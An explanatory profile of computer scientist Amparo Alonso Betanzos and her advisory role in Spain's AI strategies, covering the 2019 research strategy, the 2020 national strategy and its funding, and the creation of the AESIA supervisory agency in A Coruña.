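# Amparo Alonso Betanzos as an adviser on Spain's national AI strategy

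## Alonso Betanzos and the 2019 research strategy

Amparo Alonso Betanzos is a Spanish computer scientist who has advised the Spanish government on artificial intelligence since 2018. She holds a chair at the University of A Coruña, in Galicia. She was born in Vigo in 1961, trained as a chemical engineer and worked for a time at the Medical College of Georgia in the United States. Her projects have ranged from antenatal monitoring to wind turbines and car manufacturing, according to *Amparo Alonso*, a profile by Galicia's regional government. Her main field is machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. She works on feature selection, which means working out which of the many variables in a data set a program needs, so that it runs faster and people can follow its results more easily. *María Amparo Alonso Betanzos*, a biography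 from NTNU, the Norwegian university where she also has a professorship, lists explainable AI and "green and frugal" AI, which uses less energy and computing power, among her other research lines. In July 2026 she won Spain's José García Santesmases National Informatics Prize. The jury valued her promotion of the field as well as her research, according to Rivas Núñez (2026), in *La catedrática de la UDC Amparo Alonso, Premio Nacional de Informática*.

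From 2013 to 2021 she was also president of AEPIA, the association of Spanish AI researchers. That post is the most likely reason for her first government appointment, since it allowed her to speak for more than her own laboratory. When the science ministry published the names of its experts in 2019, it listed her under AEPIA and every other outside expert under a university or research centre.

### Two strategies, two ministries

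Spain published two AI strategies in under two years. The Ministry of Science, Innovation and Universities issued the first, the Spanish R&D&I (research, development and innovation) Strategy in Artificial Intelligence, in March 2019. It mostly covered how to organise AI research, how the state funds it and how results reach companies. The government as a whole, led by the economy ministry, issued the second, the National AI Strategy (ENIA, from its Spanish initials), in December 2020. Alonso Betanzos worked on the first as a member of the science ministry's expert group, and joined the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence in 2020.

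The government meant the research strategy to lead to a national one. On 28 December 2018 its eleven-minister committee for science policy agreed to create an interministerial group to write the national strategy. Pedro Duque, the science minister, called the research document the "embryo" of that plan. In March 2019 the trade news site ESMARTCITY (2019) reported that eleven ministries would take part and that the national strategy would be ready that year. Spain then held two general elections. In October ESMARTCITY (2019) reported that the government, by then a caretaker one, still intended to present the strategy before the end of the year. It was published about a year later, some eighteen months after the European Commission's deadline for member states. Until then, the research strategy was the only AI strategy the government had published.

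### The expert group and its work

The Ministerio de Ciencia, Innovación y Universidades' *Estrategia Española de I+D+I en Inteligencia Artificial* (2019), the original Spanish text of the research strategy, lists two joint authors, the ministry's General Secretariat for Science Policy Coordination and the Grupo de Trabajo en Inteligencia Artificial (GTIA). Five of the GTIA's sixteen members worked in ministry offices. The other eleven came from the national research council (CSIC), the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, the universities of Granada and A Coruña, the polytechnic universities of Madrid and Catalonia, a computer vision centre in Barcelona, and the technology research centre Tecnalia.

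Alonso Betanzos's membership is certain. The list of contributors includes her, and Rafael Rodrigo, the secretary general for science policy coordination, thanked her in the opening pages as president of AEPIA and professor at A Coruña. Her NTNU biography also mentions the membership and dates it to 2018.

The sources differ slightly on who ran the group. According to the official English version of the strategy, the Ministry of Science, Innovation and Universities' *Spanish RDI Strategy in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Rodrigo's office chaired the process from its start in November 2018. Rodrigo wrote that Ramón López de Mántaras, of CSIC's AI research institute, led the group. Probably Rodrigo presided and López de Mántaras directed the experts.

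The experts first agreed on a structure and proposed preliminary priorities and recommendations. The ministry then drew up the strategy, with contributions from its standing advisory council on science and after consulting the government office for the UN's 2030 development goals. The work took about four months. Because sixteen people helped prepare the text and officials finalized it, nobody can safely credit Alonso Betanzos with a particular passage, even one close to her research.

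The launch took place in Granada on 4 March 2019, and the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, closed the event. The next day's press release from the Ministerio de Ciencia, Innovación y Universidades, *Presentado el proyecto de Estrategia Española para la Inteligencia Artificial en I+D+I* (2019), lists López de Mántaras and Asunción Gómez Pérez, another GTIA member, among the participants, but not Alonso Betanzos.

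### What the strategy proposed

The ministry and the GTIA set six priorities for research policy:

- An organisation for AI research, starting with a map of who could do what in Spain and a network of research nodes that would grow into a network of centres of excellence.
- Strategic areas for the work. There were eight, from health, education and public administration to industry, security and tourism.
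- Transfer of knowledge to companies, including a shared computing platform where universities and small firms could try out a product before selling it.
- Training, both for specialists and for everyone else.
- A digital system for data, and better use of the computing infrastructure Spain already had.
- The ethics of AI, seen from the side of research.

The research strategy then made seven recommendations on matters outside the science ministry's authority. The first was to launch a national AI strategy, which an observatory could monitor. The others concerned the UN development goals, the economy, talent, public data, schools and the ethical use of AI.

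On ethics, the group and the ministry made it a condition that AI developed under the strategy should avoid social prejudices, such as those of gender and race. They wanted fundamental research on AI systems that can reason about ethics. They gave the task of judging how researchers use AI to the Spanish Research Ethics Committee, an existing independent consultative body that Alonso Betanzos joined in 2023. They also asked for an ethical code for AI, which several ministries would write together. Because the committee could only advise and the code had not yet been written, the ethics priority put no new constraint on AI developers in March 2019.

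The part on training starts from a shortage of experts across Europe. The Ministerio de Ciencia, Innovación y Universidades counted 11 master's degrees and 2 doctoral programmes devoted to AI in Spain. The country produced slightly more science and engineering graduates per head of its young population than the EU average, but with a wide gender gap. Information technology specialists made up 3% of its workforce, against 3.7% in the EU. The proposals included computational thinking in primary school, more flexible university curricula, doctoral grants reserved for AI, and courses for working doctors, lawyers and economists. Teachers would also need training. The ministry cited a French estimate that France had to triple its trained AI professionals within three years and a German plan for a hundred new professorships, but it set no comparable numerical target for Spain.

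The proposals on data were more concrete. The group and the ministry wanted publicly funded research projects to store their data where others could reuse them, in line with the European Open Science Cloud, a scheme to connect such stores across the continent. They admitted that the government's catalogue of open data was incomplete. Their most specific proposal was a National Data Institute, which would set rules for data held by national, regional and local administrations, advise them on using AI, and work out how private companies "can or must" share some of their data with the state. They also worried about false copies of public data, and wanted citizens and companies to be able to check that a figure attributed to the administration was correct and up to date.

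The strategy hardly mentions AI's own energy use, which later became a theme of Spanish policy. In its pages on the environment, it mentions an AI that respects the Earth, but it treats AI as a tool for farming, water and power grids.

### Money

The research strategy had no budget of its own. The Ministerio de Ciencia, Innovación y Universidades expected to carry it out through the State Plans, Spain's existing multi-year research funding programmes, which depended on the general state budget. New AI projects would therefore have to compete for funding in existing calls or wait for later plans to include them.

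The strategy includes a table that estimates past spending but does not commit future funds. Under the national plans in force since 2013, Spanish agencies had backed 457 AI-related projects and other actions with almost €114 million in grants and loans. Spanish participants had won another €79.3 million from the EU's Horizon 2020 programme. The largest national item was €37.7 million for research led by companies. The talent programme, the one most directly related to the training priority, came to €5.4 million.

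Even these totals are rough estimates. The agencies found the projects by searching their records for AI keywords, and assumed that the centres with Spain's top research accreditations spent 15% of that funding on AI. The drafters evidently saw the problem, because they asked for future plans to count AI money separately. They left the indicators for measuring progress to the general science strategy and to the national AI strategy, which did not yet exist.

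So the research strategy could guide funding bodies and gave the eleven ministries a starting point, but it could not by itself fund a professorship or a computer.

### Public remarks in 2019

Alonso Betanzos's public remarks from that year are few, and they concern the technology more than the government. On 5 June CSIC held a debate in Madrid on the impact of AI on society. Four of its six speakers had sat on the GTIA: López de Mántaras, Gómez Pérez, Óscar Cordón and Alonso Betanzos. *De los robots autónomos a la automatización del trabajo* (2019), a CSIC press release from the day before, summarised her view that AI helps people make decisions by using quantities of data they could not otherwise handle. She was to discuss how machines learn, and how a robot might learn from a few examples, as people do. Deep learning, the method behind most recent progress, needs very many.

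That question matters for policy in a country short of large data sets, though CSIC did not present it that way. López de Mántaras was assigned regulation and ethics. He wanted AI to strengthen human decisions and opposed handing whole tasks over to it. His position is compatible with the view CSIC attributed to Alonso Betanzos, but it should not be attributed to her. Gómez Pérez was to speak about making an AI system's decisions understandable, which is also one of Alonso Betanzos's research subjects. This overlap is a good reason not to guess who in the GTIA was behind the strategy's call for medical AI that can explain its decisions to doctors.

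She also wrote for the Galician press. La Voz de Galicia's index of her articles, *Artículos de Amparo Alonso*, lists two pieces from the second half of 2019. The first, published on 21 July and possibly co-written, was about data as the raw material of the future. According to its standfirst, data are a kind of gold within everyone's reach, but making use of them will require a new generation of highly qualified professionals. The second, published on 20 October, had a title that translates as "AI: to be or not to be in the 21st century", and its standfirst describes AI as an enormous challenge for society. Editors often write standfirsts, so these are better evidence of her topics than of her wording. The July theme matches the strategy's concern with training. However, neither the standfirsts nor CSIC's summary of her views includes an assessment of the strategy, so there is no 2019 judgement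 on its missing budget to compare with her later comments.

### An outside view of what was missing

In June 2019 the Elcano Royal Institute, a think tank in Madrid, published *Hacia un ecosistema español de Inteligencia Artificial*, a proposal based on the discussions of an independent group of academics, officials and company representatives. In it, Arteaga and Ortega (2019) argued that Spain had the researchers and the knowledge but no model for coordinating them. They credited the country with strong work on algorithms, competitive research centres in certain niches and good telecommunications, but saw serious weaknesses in large-scale data and computing capacity.

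This appears to conflict with the research strategy, in which the ministry and the GTIA described Spain's computing infrastructure as world-class and cited a network of thirteen supercomputers. Both assessments can be right, because the supercomputers served scientists, while Arteaga and Ortega were thinking of cloud systems big enough to manage industrial data and of companies that needed powerful hardware for their products.

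They also recommended that Spain commit, within three to five years, to public and private investment of around €200 million a year. They suggested a mandate from the government or parliament so that the money could be budgeted over several years, and tax incentives to attract companies. The target looks like a large increase on the ministry's estimate of under €114 million in national support over several years, although that estimate leaves out most private spending. It was modest by European standards. The Commission was proposing €20 billion a year for the whole EU, so the Elcano target would have been 1% of the total, from a country with around 8% of the EU's economy.

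Arteaga and Ortega also objected to how Spain makes strategies. In their experience, officials do most of the drafting, and companies see the text only when it is nearly final and hard to change. They argued that a plan made inside government could not properly be called national. The GTIA partly supports their criticism. It brought in eleven outsiders at the drafting stage, earlier than they said was usual, but all eleven came from research, and none represented an ordinary company, a trade union or a consumer group. That is defensible for a research strategy, but for the national strategy Arteaga and Ortega wanted wider participation, with political backing from the prime minister's office, a high commissioner or similar figure in charge, and a council of public and private members.

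## The Advisory Council and the National AI Strategy of 2020

The government created a narrower council than the one Arteaga and Ortega had proposed. On 8 July 2020 Nadia Calviño, the minister for economic affairs and digital transformation, signed an order setting up the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts to advise her ministry. The official state gazette (BOE) published the order two weeks later as *Orden ETD/670/2020, de 8 de julio* (2020).

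### What the order created

Calviño gave the council three functions:

- Advising the ministry on the design and execution of the government's AI policy, with an eye to international practice and academic knowledge.
- Assessing comments on ENIA and making proposals about it, so that the government could approve new versions.
- Advising on how to evaluate AI's impact on industry, public administration and society.

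The minister chairs the council, and the secretary of state for digitalisation and AI is the deputy chair. The minister appoints the other members, between 10 and 20 experts, for renewable two-year terms. They receive no pay, though the ministry can cover travel and subsistence. Nobody who works for the ministry or has a contract with it at the time of appointment can join. The full council must meet at least twice a year, once in each half. Only the minister can set up temporary working groups, which study particular subjects between meetings, and the minister picks the member who leads each one. The reports of the council and its groups are not binding.

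A seat therefore lets a member speak regularly with the minister and argue for changes to the strategy. The order guarantees members full autonomy and has no provision for dismissing one who disagrees with the government, although a minister can let the member's two-year term expire. A member cannot call a meeting, set the agenda, spend money or oblige the ministry to answer a report. The order also does not require the council to publish its advice, so outsiders are unlikely to be able to trace a policy back to the council. Formally, this was a weaker position than Alonso Betanzos's place in the GTIA, which co-wrote the 2019 research strategy.

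The council is easy to confuse with the International Advisory Council on AI, a separate body of 5 to 12 experts. BOE (2024) published that body's rules in June 2024.

### When Alonso Betanzos joined

Alonso Betanzos belonged to the council from 2020 to 2025. The start date comes from her NTNU biography. The end date comes from a set of biographies that La Moncloa, the prime minister's office, issued in April 2026, which doesn't give a start date for her. If the ministry kept to the two-year terms, it must have renewed her appointment at least twice. The NTNU biography supports a long membership, since it mentions an honour she received in October 2023 and still describes her as a current member.

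The month she joined is less certain, because no full list of the July 2020 members seems to be available. There were 18 members, according to *Researcher Carme Torras, member of the new artificial intelligence advisory council*, a notice from UPC, the polytechnic university in Barcelona where Torras works on robotics. Other institutions also announced members. Universidad de Granada's *El catedrático de la UGR Francisco Herrera formará parte del Consejo Asesor* (2020) is dated 21 July, and Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Manuel Cebrian elected member of the Spanish Advisory Board for Artificial Intelligence* is about a researcher working in Germany. Asunción Gómez Pérez, who had served with Alonso Betanzos in the GTIA, also joined in 2020, according to La Moncloa.

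Alonso Betanzos was probably one of the 18, but the evidence is a year in a biography, and such dates can be wrong. La Moncloa says Herrera joined in 2021, months after his university announced it. The "until 2025" in her entry may also be wrong. The known names are a poor guide to the balance of the council as well. Calviño had asked for people from science, the economy and society, but the surviving announcements come from universities and research institutes, so they concern researchers.

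### The strategy and its six axes

Pedro Sánchez presented ENIA on 2 December 2020, as La Moncloa's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2020) records. The full text, Gobierno de España's *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2020), carries the date November 2020 and the label "version 1.0". It has 30 measures, which the government grouped under six strategic axes:

- **Research and innovation.** A Spanish network of excellence in AI, more research contracts, new centres with a focus on neurotechnology, and research "missions" on large social problems.
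- **Skills and talent.** A national digital skills plan, more AI courses in universities and vocational training, and a programme to attract and keep researchers.
- **Data and infrastructure.** A Data Office with a chief data officer, shared data spaces for industry, more supercomputing, and language technology in Spanish.
- **AI in companies.** Grants for firms that adopt AI, a public-private venture capital fund called NextTech, and a National Green Algorithms Programme.
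- **AI in public administration.** An innovation laboratory called GobTechLab, AI training for civil servants, and projects in health, justice and employment.
- **Ethics and regulation.** A framework to protect individual and collective rights, with the stated aim of guaranteeing inclusion and social welfare.

Much of the first axis continues the 2019 research strategy. In a shorter version of ENIA, Gobierno de España (2020) presented the new strategy as a framework for 2020 to 2025 that built on the science ministry's work, including the map of Spain's AI capabilities presented in October 2019. The government now wanted to treat AI as a means of changing the economy and public services as well as a field of research.

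The Green Algorithms Programme, which deals with AI's own energy use, had no real counterpart in 2019. Of the 30 measures, it is the closest to Alonso Betanzos's research. But the government did not record who proposed any of them, and other researchers were working on the same problem, so this similarity does not show that she proposed it.

### The ethics axis

The government divided its ethics axis into three areas. The legal area covered protecting existing rights and looking for gaps in the law. The "socio-technical" area covered methods and standards for building automated services. The third area, ethics in the narrower sense, covered whether the use of AI fits society's values and promotes inclusion.

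The chapter sets out six principles. People should be able to understand AI systems and should supervise them continuously. Nobody should use data to harm society or violate fundamental rights. Those responsible for a system should be able to trace, audit and explain its decisions. Systems should be accessible to people of all abilities and should not discriminate. They should support people's welfare without reducing their autonomy. They should also serve ecological ends. The government specifically mentioned bias, which it said can result from training a system on data that do not represent the population it will deal with.

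Five measures were to put this into practice. The first was a national quality seal for AI, with a catalogue of checks to supplement European certification, on the grounds that a one-time certificate cannot replace continuous supervision. The second was a set of observatories, which the text describes inconsistently. In the ethics chapter, they examine the ethics and legality of algorithms that the public administration uses, which would exclude a private bank's credit-scoring system. In the summary table, they assess the social impact of algorithms, with no such limit. ESMARTCITY (2020) reported the broader version the day after the launch.

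The third measure was a Digital Rights Charter, for which the government had already held a consultation and formed an expert committee. The government hoped the charter would inspire later legislation in Spain and the EU. The fourth made the Advisory Council responsible for the national governance of AI ethics, together with a separate consultative council on digital transformation. The last was to promote public forums on AI. The government argued for these forums on the grounds that society should debate the design of AI collectively, because AI comes between citizens and their healthcare, banks or jobs and is therefore better understood as infrastructure than as a product.

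GobTechLab was to keep a register of present and future automated systems in the public administration and have each one evaluated on ethical and legal grounds. The register would have let citizens find out where the state was using algorithms. It was perhaps the most practical proposal in the chapter, but it was easier to overlook because it wasn't in the numbered list of measures.

This was a much fuller programme than the ethics priority of the 2019 research strategy, but it was still mostly non-binding. The axis included no penalties and no supervisory agency (AESIA came later), and the government expected binding rules to come from the legislation that the EU was then preparing.

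### Governance and budget

The State Secretariat for Digitalisation and AI, part of Calviño's ministry, was to coordinate the strategy with the other ministries and with regional and local governments. The Advisory Council had a larger role in the strategy than in the July order, in which Calviño had asked it to advise on evaluating AI's impact. In ENIA, the government expected the council to carry out "independent" monitoring and evaluation, and to set criteria in advance for judging AI's social and economic effects in each sector. The council was also to work on training plans and open data.

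That is a lot to ask of unpaid experts who had to meet only twice a year. The ministry had promised them staff and materials, but the order allowed no increase in staff costs. The evaluation's independence is also doubtful, since the minister in charge of the strategy would chair the body that evaluated it. Members could reach critical conclusions, but they had no assured way of making them public.

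According to the strategy's budget chapter, the state would invest €600 million between 2021 and 2023, in addition to the NextTech fund. Most of the money was to come from the EU. The government included the €600 million in its Recovery, Transformation and Resilience Plan, through which Spain spends European pandemic recovery funds, and datos.gob.es' *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2020) identifies the strategy (ENIA) as component 16 of the plan. Gobierno de España's later progress report, *Informe sobre los avances en la Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2023), put the initial allocation from the EU's recovery facility at more than €500 million.

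The €600 million budget was a real change from the unfunded research strategy of 2019. Spread evenly over three years, it came to €200 million a year, the amount Arteaga and Ortega had recommended for public and private investment together. The government suggested that this public money could attract about €3.3 billion of private investment, or €5.50 for every public euro. It cited a 2018 European Commission plan but did not show how the figure applied to Spain. The budget chapter also did not divide the €600 million among the six axes, so readers in December 2020 could not tell how much the government meant to spend on ethics or on grants to firms.

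### How far the council could have shaped ENIA

The council probably did not influence the strategy very much, at least in its first version. In the preamble to the July order, the ministry described ENIA as already at a "very advanced" stage of drafting and listed the creation of the council among the strategy's main actions. The strategy was launched less than five months after the order.

The preamble lists five challenges for Spain: digital skills, the digitalisation of small firms, access to data, the efficiency of public services, and investment in research. ENIA's introduction lists the same five in the same order and in nearly the same words. Its main addition is a concern for people at risk of social exclusion. So the ministry had settled on this list of challenges before the council could have discussed it.

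The council did contribute to the strategy. In the acknowledgements, the government credits the State Secretariat with writing ENIA, in collaboration with a working group of 22 ministries and the "working subgroups" of the Advisory Council. The council is the only outside body credited. This fits the notice from UPC, which expected the council to help finalise the strategy and put it into effect. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development described the council as the body that "develops and oversees" the strategy, which overstates its part in a text that officials had nearly finished.

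The acknowledgements don't list the council's members or link any subgroup to a chapter, so nobody can tell which passages the council changed or whether Alonso Betanzos sat in a subgroup. The council plausibly had some influence on the ethics axis, but even there the government planned to consult the council on the detailed measures after publication.

The council's better opportunity was supposed to come with the second version of the strategy. Citizens would send in comments, the council would analyse them, and the government would use its conclusions in a revised strategy, to be published by late 2022. But the government did not approve ENIA's successor until May 2024.

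### Public remarks in 2020 and 2021

Few of Alonso Betanzos's public remarks from these two years are easy to find, and she does not mention ENIA by name in any of them. The closest she comes is in an interview with the insurance company MAPFRE. It is undated, but the article refers to an AEPIA conference in September 2021 and calls her the association's chair, a post she left that year. It is probably from late 2021, about a year after the strategy's launch.

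She argued that a country which does no research of its own has to buy the results from someone else, and then "others are going to decide for you". She ranked China first in AI, because of its enormous public investment and large population on which to test systems, and the United States second, with companies spending much more than the government. Europe came third. "While the investment is less, we have talent," she said. ENIA's first two axes are consistent with this argument for spending more on research. She did not say whether €600 million was enough or how Spain should divide it.

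She also said that Europe was taking a more ethical approach, with AI at the service of people, and that its data protection laws were stronger because of a belief that "data belongs to the citizens", whereas in the United States it belongs to companies. She cited the sale of Facebook users' data without their consent and an Amazon recruitment algorithm that rejected women for technical jobs because it treated the scarcity of their CVs as a sign of lower ability. The second example illustrates the bias that the government had described in ENIA's ethics axis. Her emphasis on data differed from that of the government, which called data partly a public good and left the balance with personal rights to be worked out later.

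Alonso Betanzos spoke in most detail about women in computing. When she began teaching, around 30% of the students were women, and by the time of the interview the figure was 12%. She blamed upbringing and stereotypes, including the habit of putting the family computer in a son's bedroom. In his foreword to ENIA, Sánchez had also called the inclusion of women a priority in education, research and industry. She did not assess the government's remedies in the interview.

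### What the council did afterwards

There are few public records of the council's work. In the results summary of its May 2023 progress report, the Spanish government counted the council's creation as an achievement in AI governance but did not describe any advice the council had given.

The Advisory Council's best-documented decision came in December 2023, when the government was filling the governing board of AESIA. The agency's statutes reserved one of the nine seats for an independent AI expert, to be proposed jointly by the Council and a commission on digitalisation. That commission was part of the consultative council on digital transformation, and BOE's *Resolución de 22 de noviembre de 2020* (2020) had set its membership. The two bodies chose Nuria Oliver, an engineer who directs the ELLIS Alicante research foundation, according to ESMARTCITY, and the ministry and the agency's president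 approved the appointments.

This went beyond the 2020 order, which had let the council advise but not nominate anyone. The seat mattered because the board approves the agency's draft budget and appoints and dismisses its director. But ministry representatives held six of the other eight seats, so the expert could easily be outvoted. Alonso Betanzos was a member of the council at the time, if the dates in her biographies are right. There is no record of whether the members voted on Oliver or, if they did, how she voted.

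## Funding, supervision and ethics in practice, 2022 to 2024

In May 2023 the government published a progress report that broke down ENIA's funding by axis, which the strategy had not done. By then the government had assigned about €644 million to named programmes, more than the planned €600 million, but the report's figures show firm awards for less than a third of the amount assigned.

### What ENIA paid for

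The largest calls for grants came early. In *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial. Desarrollo y regulación*, Miguel Valle del Olmo (2022), who was in charge of AI at the State Secretariat, described four main items from the first year and a half: €105 million for companies to bring AI into their products and processes, €50 million for research "missions", €22 million for a quantum computer and €1.3 million for a university chair on AI and democracy. A year later, Gobierno de España listed only these four programmes as fully decided. The table adds up the programme figures from its progress report.

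| Axis | Assigned (€ million) | Share of total | Fully decided by May 2023 (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and innovation | 152 | 24% | 50 |
| Skills and talent | 65.4 | 10% | 1.4 |
| Data and infrastructure | 88.6 | 14% | 22 |
| AI in companies | 233.7 | 36% | 105 |
| AI in public administration | 100 | 16% | not stated |
| Ethics and regulation | 4.3 | 0.7% | none |

The last column comes to about €178 million, or 28% of the total. Several smaller language grants and two ethics contracts raise the share to just over 30%. The government said the work in public administration was under way, but did not say how much of the €100 million it had spent or give a budget for any individual project.

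The €644 million includes money from other parts of Spain's recovery plan, so it does not mean that ENIA went over budget. A funding call could be decided before any of the money was spent, and Valle del Olmo expected many projects to run until 2026.

Companies benefited most from the funding. The €105 million call funded 217 of them, 69% of which were small or medium-sized. Just over half of the proposals came from outside the technology sector. The government also funded five research mission projects in farming, energy and health. A large company led each one, with a public research body and at least five smaller firms as partners.

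The programmes that mattered most to universities moved more slowly. In May 2023 the government was still preparing the €32 million network of excellence and an €18 million scheme to attract and keep researchers. In April 2022 it had asked who would be interested in creating university chairs with companies, and received 133 replies. It did not open the €16 million call until November 2022, and by May 2023 it had not awarded the money. These measures came closest to the argument Alonso Betanzos had made to MAPFRE, that a country without its own research has to buy other people's.

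Some headline figures also need careful reading. The government advertised a €200 million neurotechnology centre, but that sum covers 15 years, and only €70 million of it came from the recovery plan. The government hoped the NextTech fund would mobilise up to €4 billion, but approved investments came to about €344 million by May 2023, excluding a pan-European initiative.

### What was missing on ethics

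The ethics axis received €4.3 million, which paid for the national quality seal and a "sandbox" in which companies try out the EU's draft rules on their own systems with help from officials. The government had hired contractors for both, but neither was operating. The share is small partly because a charter of rights costs much less than a quantum computer. The government had approved the Digital Rights Charter in the summer of 2021. ESMARTCITY (2022) reported a separate €5 million in that year's state budget to set up AESIA, the supervisory agency.

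A more serious gap concerns the state's own algorithms. In May 2023 the government was still writing a strategy for GobTechLab, its innovation laboratory, and when it described the planned work it did not mention the register of automated systems it had promised in ENIA. Meanwhile, the tax agency was using a model to detect false invoices, the social security administration had one to look for fraud in sick leave, and the labour inspectorate had a system that could open penalty proceedings. A wrong prediction by any of these could harm someone who did not know an algorithm was involved.

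The government mostly measured its own activity, counting euros, funding calls, projects and beneficiaries. It did not count how many firms had adopted AI because of a grant or how many researchers had stayed in Spain, but it still concluded that the country had made "enormous advances".

According to Valle del Olmo, the Advisory Council met often in 2021 and advised the State Secretariat on AI policy. It was probably more active than its rules required. The council was also supposed to evaluate the strategy independently, but the progress report is the government's assessment of its own work and includes no evaluation by the council. There is no public record of what Alonso Betanzos advised in the 2021 meetings.

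### AESIA and the EU AI Act

The largest change in Spain's approach to AI ethics after 2020 was the creation of AESIA, the supervisor that ENIA had lacked. In the budget law for 2022, Parliament authorised the government to pursue its creation, and in December 2022 it provided for the agency in a law on start-up companies. The government approved the agency's statute on 22 August 2023 through *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (BOE, 2023).

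The main reason for the agency was the EU AI Act, which was still a proposal. Valle del Olmo explained that the Act would ban a few uses of AI, impose requirements on high-risk ones, require transparency about others, such as deepfakes, and leave the great majority of systems unregulated. The draft also required every member state to choose a national supervisory authority. Spain decided to create a new agency for this role before the Act was in force, instead of using an existing body. The government repeatedly said this would make Spain the first EU country with such an agency.

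Under its statute, AESIA supervises AI systems, advises public and private bodies, and promotes training and awareness. It can also inspect systems and impose penalties where European law gives it that power. The statute lets the health authorities keep their powers over medicines and medical devices, and the labour inspectorate keep its powers over working conditions.

At first, AESIA had the powers of a regulator but almost no law to enforce. The government expected it to begin with voluntary supervision, through quality seals and test environments. The agency is a separate legal entity and manages itself, but it belongs to the ministry responsible for promoting AI. A company might reasonably wonder how strictly the agency would treat a system the ministry had paid for.

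### Why A Coruña

Sixteen towns and cities applied to host the agency, including Barcelona, Zaragoza and Salamanca. The government published its decision and reasons in BOE's *Orden PCM/1203/2022, de 5 de diciembre* (2022). The economy ministry scored the bids out of 87 points, with up to 48 for the location, including its transport, universities and technology companies. The three bids it put in the top band, "excellence", were A Coruña, Alicante and Granada. A commission of ministers then recommended A Coruña, and the cabinet agreed the same day. The commission's vote was unanimous, according to Ministerio de Política Territorial's *El Gobierno acuerda la sede de la Agencia Espacial Española en Sevilla* (2022).

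The city offered a building of 1,961 square metres, nearly five times the minimum. The commission also praised its university, which had carried out 74 AI projects since 2012 and taught an AI degree with Galicia's two other public universities. The commission counted 103 technology companies in the area that worked with AI. Politics also mattered, because the government wanted to move public bodies out of Madrid, and the commission noted that the state had fewer institutions in Galicia than the region's population would justify.

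The bid had weak points. Unemployment in A Coruña was below the national average, which lowered its score on that criterion. The city had not promised to cover the costs of setting up the office or supplied a detailed forecast of the agency's impact. Some of the evidence was about Galicia rather than the city. The commission gave A Coruña, a provincial capital, an excellent mark for fighting depopulation because rural Galicia is ageing, and it cited research centres at the University of Santiago under the heading of A Coruña's university. In its opinion, the commission described the winner's merits without comparing them with those of Alicante or Granada, so it is hard to tell how close the contest was.

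### Alonso Betanzos's support for the bid

Alonso Betanzos publicly supported basing Spain's artificial intelligence agency in Galicia while the contest to host it was still open. On 26 October 2022, La Voz de Galicia published her opinion column, titled "Galicia, ready to host the seat of the artificial intelligence agency" in translation. Five days earlier, A Coruña's city council had held an urgent session to back the city's bid, according to its minutes (Concello da Coruña, 2022). Only the column's title is available, so her detailed arguments are unknown. The title names Galicia rather than A Coruña, and Ourense, another Galician city, also applied.

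She was not neutral, since she worked at the University of A Coruña, whose AI research was part of the city's case. Going by the dates in her biographies, she was also on the Advisory Council at the time. Nadia Calviño, the minister who chaired the council, sat on the commission that chose the seat, and her ministry scored the bids.

Alonso Betanzos had a clear local interest in her own city's bid, which she supported in the regional newspaper, but this is not evidence that she influenced the result. The published procedure gave the Advisory Council no role, and the order does not mention her. It is quite ordinary for a professor to support her city's bid in this way. Whether readers knew about her position on the council matters more, and the newspaper's author page describes her only as a professor at the university.

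A year later, in an article from her university's technology research centre, CITIC (2023), she described the result as a shared success and praised the city council, the provincial council and the regional government for joining forces. She said people's excitement about the agency "was noticeable in the street".

The agency took longer to reach A Coruña. The government had used an urgent procedure to choose the seat, and the 2023 statute provided for the city to hand over its building, La Terraza, when the statute was approved. The two sides signed the agreement on 18 June 2024, according to Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2024). Staff began working in the city only in February 2025, more than two years after it won the seat, and they used temporary offices because La Terraza needed a complete renovation, according to Casadomo (2025).

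### Green algorithms

The government asked for ideas for the National Green Algorithms Programme in November 2021 and received 88 responses. It presented the programme in December 2022 with four aims: make the development of AI models more energy-efficient, use efficient computing infrastructure, bring green AI and blockchain into companies, and stimulate the Spanish market for such products.

In May 2023 the government was seeking contractors for the practical work, which consisted of €3.7 million of consultancy, software and support, about 0.6% of the money it had assigned under ENIA. The contractors were to write a manual of good practice and develop a certification scheme so that Spanish suppliers could show customers that their systems used less energy. This could help companies that already wanted efficient AI, but it would not oblige others to measure or reduce their consumption.

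Alonso Betanzos discussed green AI in November 2023, when the Royal Academy of Exact, Physical and Natural Sciences, which advises the government on science policy, made her a corresponding member. She planned to give her entrance speech on the topic in early 2024, and CITIC described it as "in tune" with the government's plan. The government's programme covers both of the areas CITIC distinguished: "green in AI", building algorithms that reach the same result with fewer resources, and "green by AI", using AI to solve environmental problems.

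Her work on feature selection shows one way to reduce computation. A program that predicts as well from 20 variables as from 2,000 usually has far less to compute. The size of the reduction depends on the task, and the largest language models need other methods as well.

She also said that sustainability was one of AESIA's priorities, and that this helped to put the centre's work "on the global technology map". The agency's statute includes promoting the sustainable use of AI among its aims. Although CITIC was publicising its own researcher, it did not suggest that she had helped to design the government's programme.

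On policy in general, Alonso Betanzos said it was important for politicians to take account of what scientists and technologists know, so that their decisions would be better informed. She also argued that the public should treat science as part of culture, since ignorance "makes us less free and more manageable". She did not discuss whether the government had listened to its Advisory Council, or whether €3.7 million was enough for green algorithms.

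### Law, ethics and the speed of technology

A week before that article, on 3 November 2023, La Voz de Galicia published a piece under her name titled "Technology moves faster than legislation, we have to be more agile". The newspaper illustrated it with a photograph of the leaders at Bletchley Park, where the British government had just held an international summit on AI safety. Only the title is available, so it is unclear who "we" are and whether she wanted quicker laws, more flexible ones or something else.

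Spain's experience gives the claim some support. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the EU was still negotiating it when she wrote. Spain tried to move quickly by creating its supervisor early and testing the draft rules in a sandbox, but the government approved the sandbox decree only in November 2023, more than two and a half years after the Commission's proposal.

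On 11 December 2023, days after EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the Act, the newspaper published her column "Artificial intelligence, ethics and rights". Its text is not available either, and the title does not indicate what she thought of the agreement.

### The 2024 AI Strategy

When the government approved ENIA's delayed successor in May 2024, it announced €1.5 billion for 2024 and 2025. That is €750 million a year, compared with the €200 million a year planned for ENIA.

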